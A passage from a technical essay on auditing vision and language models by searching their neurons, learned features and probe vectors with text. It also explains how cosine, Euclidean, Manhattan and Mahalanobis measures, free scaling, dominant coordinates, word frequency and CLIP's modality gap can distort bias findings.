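An auditor can measure how much a ranking depends on the choice of words by writing five phrases for each pole, such as "a work of political protest" and "a purely decorative work". Pairing them gives 25 possible axes. The auditor scores the corpus on all of them, subtracts the average for each axis, and records how far each item's rank moves between axes. Averaging the five phrases at each pole can give the main axis, as it does with word vectors. If the African masks stayed near the top of SigLIP's ranking on most of the 25 axes and outside the top third in OpenAI's CLIP, the wording would be an unlikely explanation for the difference. Significance tests, which a later section covers, can then show whether a group of only 15 masks is large enough to rule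 out chance.

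## Searching a model's neurons and features by text

The results of searching a museum's pictures depend on both the model and the museum's collection. An auditor can examine the model more directly by searching its internal parts. A neural network contains thousands of neurons, each computing one number, called its activation, for every input. If a skin-cancer classifier has a neuron that activates mainly on pictures containing a ruler, an auditor would like to find it by typing "ruler".

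Most image classifiers have no text encoder, so we can't directly compare a text query with their neurons. A neuron's activation is also a single number, while a phrase's embedding is a long list of numbers. To search neurons by text, we must first represent each one as a vector in a space that also contains text embeddings.

### From a neuron to a vector

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, get this vector from a second model such as CLIP. Their software runs a collection of images through the audited model and keeps, for each neuron, the images that activate it most. It then estimates which pixels caused the activation and crops away the rest, because a neuron may respond to a small part of a picture. The second model embeds the crops, and the software averages the results:

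$$\vartheta_k=\frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x\in E_k}F(x)$$

Here $E_k$ is the set of crops for neuron $k$, $F$ is the second model's image encoder, and $\vartheta_k$ is the neuron's new vector. In tests with ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, 30 crops per neuron were enough to give a stable average.

An auditor can now search the neurons as if they were pictures in a museum. With $q$ as the embedding of the query and $q_0$ as that of an empty template, such as "a photo of" with nothing after it, each neuron's score is

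$$\cos(q,\vartheta_k)-\cos(q_0,\vartheta_k)$$

The subtraction matters because some neurons' crops lie closer to text in general than others do. Suppose one neuron has a cosine of 0.29 with "ruler" and 0.26 with the empty template, and another has 0.27 and 0.22. Subtracting puts the second neuron first, with 0.05 against 0.03. Dreyer and colleagues report that the subtraction made the neurons' labels more faithful.

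### Horns, carts and palm trees

They first searched ResNet50v2, a widely used classifier trained on ImageNet. A query for "person" returned a neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin. A query for "watermark" found neurons that respond to text printed over a picture. Earlier researchers had discovered these neurons more or less by chance. The classifier had over a hundred neurons related to dogs, but none for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford.

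To audit a whole category, Dreyer and colleagues listed concepts that should matter for it and concepts that should not. For "Ox", the first list included curved horns and a wide muzzle, and the second included palm trees and carts. They gave each neuron its highest score from either list and used a separate method to estimate how much it contributed to the classifier's decisions. Neurons for carts, palm trees and Indian people contributed to "Ox", presumably because many of the training photographs show farmers ploughing. Some of these neurons had matched the empty template at least as well as any concept on an earlier list, and the researchers identified them by looking at the crops.

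They repeated the audit for 26 other categories and found background or misleading concepts in every one, including snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and a Black person for "steel drum". The test is strict, since one relevant neuron about snow is enough for "shovel" to fail. The scores also depend on the lists. A neuron matches a list if its highest score is above zero, so a longer list gives it more chances to match. Zero is no more neutral here than on a bipolar axis, because the score is the difference between two cosines, one of which is for an empty phrase.

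The best evidence for the ox finding therefore comes from testing the classifier's output. Dreyer and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of the misleading concepts and compared their "Ox" scores with those of real ox photographs. When the pictures contained only one of the concepts, a random ox photograph scored higher than a random generated picture more than 98% of the time. When the pictures showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the figure fell to 91%, and "Ox" was among the classifier's top five predictions for over half of those pictures. So the association is real, but it doesn't have much effect unless several of the concepts appear together.

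### The melanoma audit

The same method can check whether a medical model uses the signs that doctors use. Fraunhofer HHI, the institute that developed SemanticLens, gives an example on its *SemanticLens* web page of checking whether a network has learned to associate a blue-whitish veil with melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues audited a classifier trained on a public dataset of 25,331 skin images to separate melanoma from everything else. They used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions for the embeddings. They searched for concepts from a checklist that dermatologists use, such as "asymmetric lesion" and "ragged border", and for known nuisances such as hairs, rulers and plasters.

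The classifier had neurons for the blue-white veil and irregular streaks, as it should. It also had neurons for measurement scales, blue plasters and reddened skin. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while scales counted slightly more towards "melanoma".

They then tried two repairs. The first removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output. The second retrained the model on cleaned data, with rulers, plasters and red tints added to random images so that these no longer predicted anything. Both improved accuracy on clean test images, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. Retraining also made the model much less sensitive to the nuisances, but removing neurons hardly did. With the neurons removed, the model's accuracy on images without melanoma still dropped by over 20% when Dreyer and colleagues added a red tint to them.

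A text search can find a neuron for red skin, but the rest of the network may respond to redness too, which limits what the search can establish. The direction of the error is also surprising. The red-skin neuron had counted towards "not melanoma", but accuracy fell on images without melanoma, which with only two classes means that the model called more of them melanoma. An auditor who had predicted the model's errors from that one neuron would have been wrong. Perhaps a tint over the whole picture affects the model differently from naturally red skin, or other neurons respond to red in the opposite way.

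### When a second model supplies the names

The main objection to this kind of search is that the association it finds may come from the labelling model rather than the audited classifier. The classifier only determines which crops represent a neuron, while CLIP determines how close those crops are to the word "man". For example, a hospital's image classifier could have a neuron for white coats that activates equally whoever wears the coat. If CLIP places white coats near "man", a search for "man" will rank this neuron high, and the auditor may report a gender bias that the classifier does not have.

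The labelling model can also hide differences between features. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and on a striped boarfish, which have similar meanings but may play very different roles in a model that has to tell the two animals apart. Negative results can also be misleading, because if the labelling model cannot recognise an Angus, the search will find no Angus neuron even if there is one.

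Dreyer and colleagues checked their embeddings against human judgement. More than 218 online participants looked at sets of crops and judged, for instance, how similar two sets were or how clear their common theme was. Their answers correlated above 0.74 with measures computed from the embeddings. Newer versions of CLIP generally agreed with people better than older ones, so the choice of labelling model matters. However, agreement with people cannot rule out a shared stereotype, because the correlation also goes up if both CLIP and the participants associate white coats with men.

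The tests with generated ox pictures and tinted skin images answer the objection better, because they measure the audited model's behaviour and CLIP assigns none of the scores. The finding about steel drums needs a similar test, for example with photographs of the same drum played by people of different skin colours. An easier first step is to look at the crops and repeat the search with a labelling model trained on other data.

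Looking at a neuron's crops can change its label considerably. The SemanticLens paper at one point describes neuron 179 in the classifier's third layer as responding to long-furred animals on grass, and at another to Indian people. One of these descriptions may be a misprint. If not, the neuron responds to more than one thing, which is common. Averaging the crops' embeddings works badly for such neurons. If half of a neuron's crops show cats and half show cars, and the two groups' embeddings are at right angles, the average has a cosine of only 0.71 with each group. Another neuron with less relevant but more uniform crops could then rank higher in a search for "cat".

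### Writing an embedding as a list of words

An audit of CLIP does not need a second model to name concepts, because CLIP's own text encoder can do it. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, by Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, describes a method that starts with a picture's embedding and looks for a short list of words whose weighted sum reproduces it. The usual search goes the other way, from a word to pictures. SpLiCE relies on the same additive structure that makes summed queries possible.

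The words come from a dictionary of 15,000 entries, made up of the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of web captions. Bhalla and colleagues removed near-duplicates and sexually explicit material. Since CLIP places pictures and texts in separate regions, they also subtracted the average picture from every picture and the average dictionary entry from every entry, then rescaled the results to length 1. With $z$ as the picture's embedding and $C$ as the matrix whose columns are the dictionary vectors, the ideal solution is

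$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert w\rVert_0\quad\text{such that}\quad \cos(Cw,z)\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

The vector $w$ contains one weight for each entry, and $\lVert w\rVert_0$ is the number of weights that are not zero. The method thus looks for the fewest words that come close enough to the picture. Checking every combination of 15,000 words would take far too long, so the software solves an easier problem instead:

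$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert Cw-z\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The first term measures the error, and $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights, so $\lambda$ sets how heavily the use of words is penalized. If the dictionary had only two words, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the picture were at (0.96, 0.28), each weight would be the matching coordinate minus $\lambda$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.2$ the weights are 0.76 and 0.08. With $\lambda=0.3$ they are 0.66 and 0, so the second word drops out of the list. Whether a weak association is listed therefore depends partly on the auditor's choice of $\lambda$. Bhalla and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that most pictures got 5 to 20 words.

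For a photograph of a knife stabbing an orange with a sad face, the list included "vitamin c", "oranges", "depression" and "unhappy". All weights have to be positive because a negative amount of a concept such as "tiger" has no clear meaning. Bhalla and colleagues also found that antonyms are not each other's negatives in CLIP's latent space, which is another reason not to treat the two ends of a bipolar axis as exact opposites.

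Replacing the embedding with a few words lowers accuracy only slightly on simple tasks. On celebrity portraits, accuracy fell from 98% to 97% for recognising gender and from 91% to 88% for recognising glasses. Setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero lowered accuracy further to 69% for glasses but only to 96% for gender, which is some evidence that the weights represent the concepts the words name. However, the embeddings rebuilt from the words were often no closer to the originals than those rebuilt from a dictionary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues believe that the missing part is mostly meaningless noise. Some of it could also be meaning that has no short name, and an auditor couldn't tell which from the word list.

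The method can also hide the associations an auditor is looking for. If CLIP's vector for "nurse" is already similar to its vector for "woman", "nurse" alone may represent a picture of a female nurse well enough that "woman" does not appear in the list. The stereotype would then be in the dictionary vector for "nurse", and the auditor would have to compare the word vectors with one another to find it.

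SpLiCE is more convincing as a way of describing a collection. Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the pictures in CIFAR100, a small benchmark dataset, and added up the weights for each category. "Bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for "woman". For "man", the only clothing among the top 50 was "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". When they checked the pictures, at least 70 of the 600 in the "woman" category showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partially undressed. This confirms a bias in the dataset but is little evidence about CLIP, which seems to have described the pictures correctly.

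### Learned features in image-text models

A dictionary of words contains only concepts that someone has named. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from the embeddings. It is a small network that turns each embedding into a long list of weights, nearly all of them zero, and uses them to combine dictionary vectors into an approximation of the embedding. Training adjusts both steps to reduce the difference between the approximation and the original. Researchers call the learned entries features and hope that each one represents a single concept, which many neurons do not.

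In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and Apple's AIMv2, using 600,000 embeddings of photographs and their captions. Their online tool, VLM-Explore, shows the features as points on a map. Clicking on a point brings up the examples that activate that feature most, so users can judge what it represents.

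Almost all features turned out to respond either to pictures or to texts, hardly ever to both. An auditor who embeds the word "kitchen" and checks which features activate will therefore mostly find text features. To find their counterparts among the picture features, Papadimitriou and colleagues define a bridge score for each pair:

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\right]\cdot\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

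The first factor is the average, over matching picture-caption pairs, of feature $i$'s weight in the picture multiplied by feature $j$'s weight in the caption. The second is the cosine between the two features' dictionary vectors. For example, if a picture feature has weights of 2, 1, 0 and 0 across four pairs, and a text feature has weights of 1, 1, 0 and 1, the products average 0.75. If the dictionary vectors have a cosine of 0.4, the bridge score is 0.3. If the vectors are at right angles, the score is zero, however often the features occur together.

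A high bridge score between a picture feature for kitchens and a text feature for women would be worth investigating. But the score's first factor depends heavily on which photographs and captions were averaged, so a collection with many women in kitchens would raise the score even if the second factor, the cosine, stayed the same. The cosine depends on the model's geometry as the autoencoder has captured it. Auditors should look at the two factors separately.

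They should also check that the feature exists in more than one dictionary. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, changing only the random starting point, and matched the features of each pair of dictionaries as closely as possible. The average similarity was 0.16, but it was 0.92 among the 512 most active of the 4,096 features, which account for about 99% of all activation. The common features are thus reliable, which is reassuring for anyone who wants a general picture of the model. Most of the rare ones are not, so an auditor looking for something unusual, such as a ruler beside a mole, might find a feature for it in one training run but not in the next.

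Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHT*, train the autoencoder on small patches of a picture, so that a feature also has a location. They use a hierarchical version, in which the first group of features has to rebuild the embedding alone and later groups add detail. The first group therefore learns broad concepts. To find out which features belong under which, they compute how much of feature $j$'s activation falls on patches where feature $k$ is active too:

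$$D_{jk}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[k\text{ is active in patch }i]\;A_{ji}}{\sum_i A_{ji}}$$

where $A_{ji}$ is the activation of feature $j$ in patch $i$. If the result is at least 0.75, $k$ becomes a parent of $j$. For example, 90% of the activation for "leatherback turtle" might fall on patches where "turtle" is active, but only 12% of the activation for "turtle" on patches with "leatherback turtle". "Turtle" is then the parent. Working with patches keeps "cow" from becoming a child of "field" merely because cows stand in fields.

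However, the rule does not distinguish a subtype from a stereotype. If a feature for nurses were active almost only on patches where a feature for women was active, "nurse" would become a child of "woman", just as "leatherback turtle" is a child of "turtle". This is useful to an auditor because $D$ measures an association directly, but the result again depends on the pictures as well as the model.

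Insight names features using CLIP's own text encoder. It adds the vectors of a feature's parents to the feature's own dictionary vector, then picks the word whose embedding is closest to the result. This avoids the need for an outside labelling model, although Insight does smooth the patches using a layer trained to imitate DINO, another vision model.

### Describing the features of a language model

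Language models have no text encoder that can label their features, so the usual solution is to collect passages that activate a feature and ask another language model what they have in common. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) does this for 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small open model. For each feature, OpenAI's GPT5-mini read the 16 passages with the strongest activation and wrote a short description, which another model then embedded. The paper's tool, Concept Explorer, arranges the embeddings on a map with several levels, so users can start from broad groups and zoom in on rare features.

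The second-model problem arises twice here. Two features are neighbours on the map if their descriptions are similar, even if SmolLM2 uses them in unrelated ways. The published descriptions seem to contain an example of how this goes wrong. The prompt for GPT5-mini marked the activating word in each passage with double angle brackets. Several descriptions then mention these brackets as part of what the feature responds to, and Marcílio-Jr and Eler list them among the concepts that their tool revealed. SmolLM2's features probably don't respond to the brackets specifically, and the brackets seem to have entered the map through the prompt.

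Marcílio-Jr and Eler present one demonstration and don't measure how accurate the descriptions are. An auditor can test a description by writing new sentences that fit it and others that don't, running them through the language model, and checking whether the feature activates on the right ones.

### Binding concepts to roles

A list of active features has the same weakness as an AND query. It may contain "surgeon", "patient", "man" and "woman" without showing whether the surgeon is the man or the woman. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025) uses an algebra that records such pairings. It assigns each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 numbers, each 1 or −1. Random vectors this long are almost at right angles to one another.

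To bind two concepts, one multiplies their vectors number by number, written $\odot$. To combine several pairs, one adds them up. The statement that Denmark's currency is the krone and Mexico's is the peso becomes

$$y=(\text{Denmark}\odot\text{krone})+(\text{Mexico}\odot\text{peso})$$

To ask about Mexico, one multiplies by its vector again. Since every number in it is 1 or −1, multiplying it by itself gives only ones, and

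$$\text{Mexico}\odot y=(\text{Mexico}\odot\text{Denmark}\odot\text{krone})+\text{peso}$$

The first term resembles no concept on the list, so it acts as noise. The result has a cosine of about 0.71 with "peso" and close to 0 with everything else. In practice, Bronzini and colleagues also reduce every number in $y$ to its sign, which loses some information about the parts. By the same method, "surgeon" bound to "man" plus "patient" bound to "woman" gives a different vector from the reverse pairing, and querying either vector for "surgeon" returns the concept bound to it.

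Language models do not store facts in this format, so their activations have to be translated into it. Bronzini and colleagues give a language model an unfinished analogy such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico :" and record the activations of the second half of its layers at the last symbol. They condense these into one vector and train an encoder network to turn it into $y$. They report that the method consistently finds meaningful concepts in a range of language models.

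It is hard to tell how much of the answer comes from the encoder. During training, the correct $y$ includes "peso", which the language model has not yet produced. The tests use a new wording ("Denmark is to krone as…") but the same pairs of words, so an encoder that had memorised the pair "Mexico" and "peso" could pass by recognising "Mexico" in the activations. One control would be training the same encoder on a language model with random weights. If the result still included "peso", the association would be coming from the encoder.

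### Comparing the weight vectors of probes

A simpler approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, for each concept and compare the probes. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's activations. The weights form a vector in the model's latent space that points from inputs without the concept towards inputs with it. The angle between two of these vectors measures how the model relates the two concepts.

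Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, did this with six kinds of moral concern from a theory in psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe learned to separate sentences about one concern from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. The six vectors would almost coincide if the language model represented only that a text is about morality, and would be at right angles if it represented the concerns as unrelated. Their average cosine was 0.26, so the model's representations of the concerns are distinct but partly overlap.

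For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson trained another set of probes in the same way on non-moral concepts, and their average cosine was 0.013. Contrasting any kind of content with neutral sentences therefore doesn't explain the shared part. It could still be emotional charge, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, because sentences about harm or betrayal are more upsetting than neutral ones. Testing non-moral sentences about illness or accidents would help separate emotional charge from morality. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the candidate sentences from handwritten examples, and any patterns in how it writes about morality could also make the six vectors more alike.

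The theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and the other three concerns form another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this grouping, but the test could not have reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05. There are only ten ways to split six concerns into two groups of three, so even a perfect result would have a p-value of 0.10.

Small samples are a wider problem for the method. Each probe had 2,049 numbers to learn from 64 sentences, and many different vectors can separate so few examples. Reblitz-Richardson therefore retrained each probe on 200 resampled versions of its data to see how far the vector moved. Sample size matters most for a further experiment on dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain, which sets care against authority. Pairs of probes whose dilemmas shared a concern had an average cosine of 0.273,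 compared with 0.196 for other pairs. But most of each dilemma's vector lay outside the plane defined by the vectors for its two concerns, and Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the conflict itself. Part of that remainder may be noise, as there were only 20 scenarios for each pair of concerns. Training two probes on separate halves of a larger set would show how much, because only a real representation of the conflict would appear in both.

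## How the choice of distance changes the answer

Most findings so far rest on cosines, including those about the angles between probe vectors. Other measures exist, and imgs.ai lets its users choose one. If an auditor reports that surgeons lie closer to "man" than to "woman", the finding should hold under other measures. For many searches, the common measures all rank items in the same order, so the result cannot change. For others, a different measure or a seemingly harmless change to the vectors puts a different item first.

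### Where the measures agree

Suppose every stored item $x$ has length 1. Its squared Euclidean distance from a query $q$ is then

$$\lVert q-x\rVert^2=\lVert q\rVert^2+1-2\,q\cdot x$$

The first two terms are the same for every item, so the item with the largest dot product also has the smallest distance. The cosine is the dot product divided by the query's length, so it ranks the items in the same order. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) proves the equivalence when the query also has length 1. CLIP and EmbeddingGemma 2 both compare vectors of length 1, so an auditor who gets the same neighbours from them with cosine and Euclidean distance has no further confirmation of the result.

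The equivalence holds for the order of single items but can fail for group averages. Suppose one group has two items with cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 to a query, and another has two items that both have cosines of 0.52. The second group is closer by average cosine (0.52 against 0.50), but the first is closer by average Euclidean distance (0.89 against 0.98). Anyone who compares the average closeness of men and women to a concept should choose the measure before looking at the results.

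### Where the nearest item changes

When the items differ in length, the three measures can each rank a different item first. The table shows made-up items and a query at (3, 4), with the best value for each measure in bold.

| Item | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (6, 8) | 50 | **1.00** | 5.00 |
| (4, 4) | 28 | 0.99 | **1.00** |
| (12, 5) | **56** | 0.86 | 9.06 |

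The first item points in exactly the same direction as the query, the second lies next to it, and the third has the largest dot product because its vector is long. A vector's length can carry information. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) studied CLIP's embeddings before they are scaled to length 1. Among COCO captions, those with the longest vectors were unusual ones, such as "I am not sure what this image is". A dot-product search over these raw vectors would tend to favour unusual captions.

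Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. It can disagree with the cosine even when all vectors have length 1. For example, suppose a query is at (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2), item A is at (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, −0.1) and item B is at (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, −0.2). Item A has the higher cosine (0.94 against 0.92), but item B has the smaller Manhattan distance (0.4 against 0.6). Euclidean distance squares the differences, so B's single large difference counts for more. An auditor needs a special reason to use Manhattan distance because it also depends on the direction of the coordinate axes. Rotating all of CLIP's embeddings together would change the Manhattan distances but leave every dot product and the training formula unchanged.

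Mahalanobis distance measures differences relative to how much the items vary in each direction:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-y)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1. An item that differs from the query only by 0.3 in the first coordinate then has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, and an item that differs only by 0.2 in the second has a distance of 2. By Euclidean distance, the second item would be closer. Whitening subtracts the average from the vectors and rescales the space so that the items vary equally in every direction. Euclidean distance in the new space then equals Mahalanobis distance in the old one.

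*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that any invertible linear transformation preserves the information in a set of embeddings but can change the cosines between them. A linear classifier could compensate by adjusting its weights, but a list of nearest neighbours has no weights to adjust, so anyone using one needs some justification for the scale of each dimension.

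### When training leaves the scale free

For some models there is no such justification. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show this for linear models of the kind that recommend films. Let $X$ be a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, recording who watched what. The model learns two matrices, $A$ and $B$, such that $XAB^{\top}$ approximates $X$. Each row of $B$ is the embedding of a film, each row of $XA$ is the embedding of a user, and their dot product is the predicted interest. One common training objective is to minimise

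$$\lVert X-XAB^{\top}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert AB^{\top}\rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the second discourages large values. $A$ and $B$ appear only as the product $AB^{\top}$. Now multiply each dimension of $A$ by some positive number and divide the same dimension of $B$ by it. With these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, the new product is

$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^{\top}=A\,D\,D^{-1}B^{\top}=AB^{\top}$$

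The predictions and the penalty are unchanged, so the objective gives no reason to prefer one $D$ over another. But the cosine between two films with embeddings $b_i$ and $b_j$ becomes

$$\frac{b_i^{\top}D^{-2}\,b_j}{\lVert D^{-1}b_i\rVert\,\lVert D^{-1}b_j\rVert}$$

which does depend on $D$. For example, take two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0, and a user at (2, 1), whose predicted interest in them is 3 and 1. Dividing the films' second coordinate by 3 and multiplying the user's by 3 leaves both predictions as they were, but the films' cosine rises to 0.8. Doing the same to the first coordinate gives −0.8. The same model can thus make the two films look unrelated, similar or opposed.

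If the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are films, one permitted choice of $D$ gives every pair of different films a cosine of exactly 0. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Three moderate choices of scale produced very different similarity patterns from the same data.

The result depends on the training objective. Another common objective replaces the penalty with $\lambda(\lVert XA\rVert^2+\lVert B\rVert^2)$, which penalizes the size of each factor separately. Stretching one factor then increases its penalty, and the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of similarity. They propose training on the cosine itself as one remedy.

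CLIP, as Bouhsine points out, and many sentence encoders scale their vectors to length 1 before computing the training loss. Stretching a dimension would then change the cosines and therefore the loss, so the scale is not left free. Scaling vectors to length 1 only after training does not have the same effect, because it cannot undo a stretch already in them.

Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, though their proof covers only linear models. Internal activations are more vulnerable to these problems than finished embeddings, because the training loss usually doesn't include cosines between activations. For the probes in the previous section, doubling one activation and halving a probe's weight for it doesn't change the probe's output, but it changes the probe's angle to the other probes. A comparison with control probes, like the one on non-moral concepts,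 is therefore more informative than the cosine alone.

### A few dimensions can decide the cosine

Even without a free scale, a handful of coordinates can outweigh hundreds of others. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but without the first coordinate it would be 0. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for such coordinates in four language models: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate,

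$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i\frac{u_i\,v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

so they could average each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 supplied more than 99% of the average cosine. In two older sets of word vectors, no coordinate supplied more than about 11%.

A large but constant coordinate raises all cosines without changing their order much. A large coordinate that varies is more harmful because it can change the order. To separate the two cases, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the dominant coordinates and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. When they deleted one coordinate in BERT's second-to-last layer, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones, so that coordinate had almost entirely determined which words counted as similar.

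The models themselves relied much less on these coordinates. Setting the coordinates to zero hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. In all four models, some of the coordinates responded strongly to full stops or to the first position in the text, so an auditor who compared "nurse" at the start of one sentence with "woman" in the middle of another might be measuring word position.

Standardising the coordinates (subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation) brought the cosines closer to human similarity ratings in nearly all layers. Subtracting the average alone often helped too, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary too much.

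These four models date from 2018 and 2019, and their makers did not train them to produce meaningful cosines. Image-text models are trained to do so, yet they still have dominant coordinates. Levi and Gilboa found that two of the 512 coordinates in a version of CLIP are enough to distinguish every COCO image from every caption. The older results don't establish whether the text-embedding models of 2025 and 2026 have dominant coordinates. EmbeddingGemma 2's training penalty pushes random pairs towards right angles, which works against a large constant coordinate, but other models may lack such a penalty. The test requires only a few thousand random texts and the formula above, so auditors can run it on any model before an audit.

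### Common and rare words

A word's cosines also depend on how often it occurs in the training data. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry". Experts had labelled whether the word means the same thing in both sentences. The researchers classified the meanings as the same if the cosine between BERT's two embeddings of the word exceeded 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training examples. In the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, the experts had labelled 54% as having the same meaning, but only 25% exceeded the threshold. The effect of frequency remained after controlling for the number of senses a word has.

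The embeddings of frequent words seem to be more spread out. Zhou and colleagues embedded ten occurrences each of 39,621 words and found that the smallest ball containing a word's embeddings tended to be larger for more frequent words, with a correlation of 0.62. Adding frequency to a linear prediction of human ratings raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%. The survey *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) describes a later method that discounts a vector's length according to the word's frequency, and reports that this resolves the problem.

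Older models with one vector per word have a different bias. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) reports that words of similar frequency lie closer together in these models than their meanings justify. In CLIP, common things seem to have higher cosines. Levi and Gilboa define an item's conformity as its average cosine with all other items of its kind, and show that it can be predicted almost exactly from the item's cosine with the average embedding. Everyday scenes in COCO had high conformity, and pictures of distinctive people or objects had low conformity. Levi and Gilboa argue that CLIP places frequent concepts near the average because many captions fit them, but they could not count how frequent the concepts were without CLIP's training data.

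This matters when an audit compares groups whose names differ in frequency. If a model puts common first names closer to "pleasant" than rare ones, and the common names mostly belong to one ethnic group, frequency alone could produce an apparent ethnic bias. No single correction works for every model, because the direction of the effect varies between models. It is safer to choose names of similar frequency or to add a control group of rare names from the majority group.

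### Why images and texts lie apart

In models like CLIP, an item's cosines depend more on whether it is a picture or a text than on how frequent it is. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 COCO images and their captions with CLIP and found the two groups in completely separate regions, with centres 0.82 apart. They named this separation the modality gap and also found it in models for videos, medical images and proteins.

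Liang and colleagues trace the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings to two causes. The first is that a deep network with random weights maps all inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained image network, pairs of embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. CLIP has two encoders with different random weights, so it starts with two cones. The second cause is that training keeps the image and text embeddings apart. When Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's finished image and text embeddings towards each other, the training loss rose.

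Small versions of CLIP were trained from scratch to compare how the starting point and training affect the gap between text and image embeddings. With ordinary random weights, the gap was 1.19 before training and 1.30 after. When the text embeddings were first rotated onto the image embeddings, the gap started at 0.04 and grew to 0.75. Training can thus create a gap, but the starting point affects its size.

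Later papers differ on which cause is essential. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes an idealised experiment in which the gap appeared even without the initial cones and other suspected causes. It proposes the name "contrastive gap", after contrastive learning, CLIP's type of training. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) attributes the gap to the data, because a caption mentions only part of what a picture shows. In an artificial dataset where both sides contained the same information, training closed even a large initial gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) attributes the gap to using the contrastive loss with two independent encoders, and rules out the data, the starting weights and the temperature.

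The temperature is 1 divided by the factor $t$ in CLIP's training formula. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, further training at a high temperature greatly reduced or closed the modality gap, which makes it hard to rule out temperature as a cause. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that most of these explanations of the gap are based on numerical examples with few data pairs, which may explain why they conflict. None of them attributes the gap to the particular concepts an auditor asks about.

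Levi and Gilboa describe the two regions in the most detail. Before CLIP's embeddings are scaled to length 1, those of images lie near the surface of one ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and those of texts lie near the surface of another. Neither ellipsoid has embeddings near its centre. Both are tilted, and shifted from the origin by about their own size. Levi and Gilboa moved the image ellipsoid towards and away from the origin and found that the training loss was lowest close to its actual position.

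They also suggest a use for the gap between images and texts. A common scene may have an unusual caption, so the picture should lie near the average and the caption far from it, which is easier if images and texts have separate regions. The distributions of conformity for images and texts matched best near the ellipsoids' actual positions. This shows that the arrangement suits the training loss, but that may not be why training produces the gap.

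### Comparing a picture's score with a text's

The gap makes it meaningless to compare an image-text cosine with a text-text cosine. The figures from Liang and colleagues show how large the error can be. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine between the members of a group is almost exactly the squared length of the group's average vector. It was 0.47 for images in CLIP and 0.51 for texts. Let $c$ be the average cosine between an image and a text. If all the figures come from the same version of CLIP, the distance between the centres gives

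$$0.82^2=0.47+0.51-2c$$

so $c$ is about 0.15. A typical pair of unrelated captions therefore scores 0.51, and a typical unrelated image and caption 0.15. If "nurse" and "woman" had a cosine of 0.7 as texts, and photographs of nurses averaged 0.25 with "a photo of a woman", the stereotype could still be stronger in the photographs.

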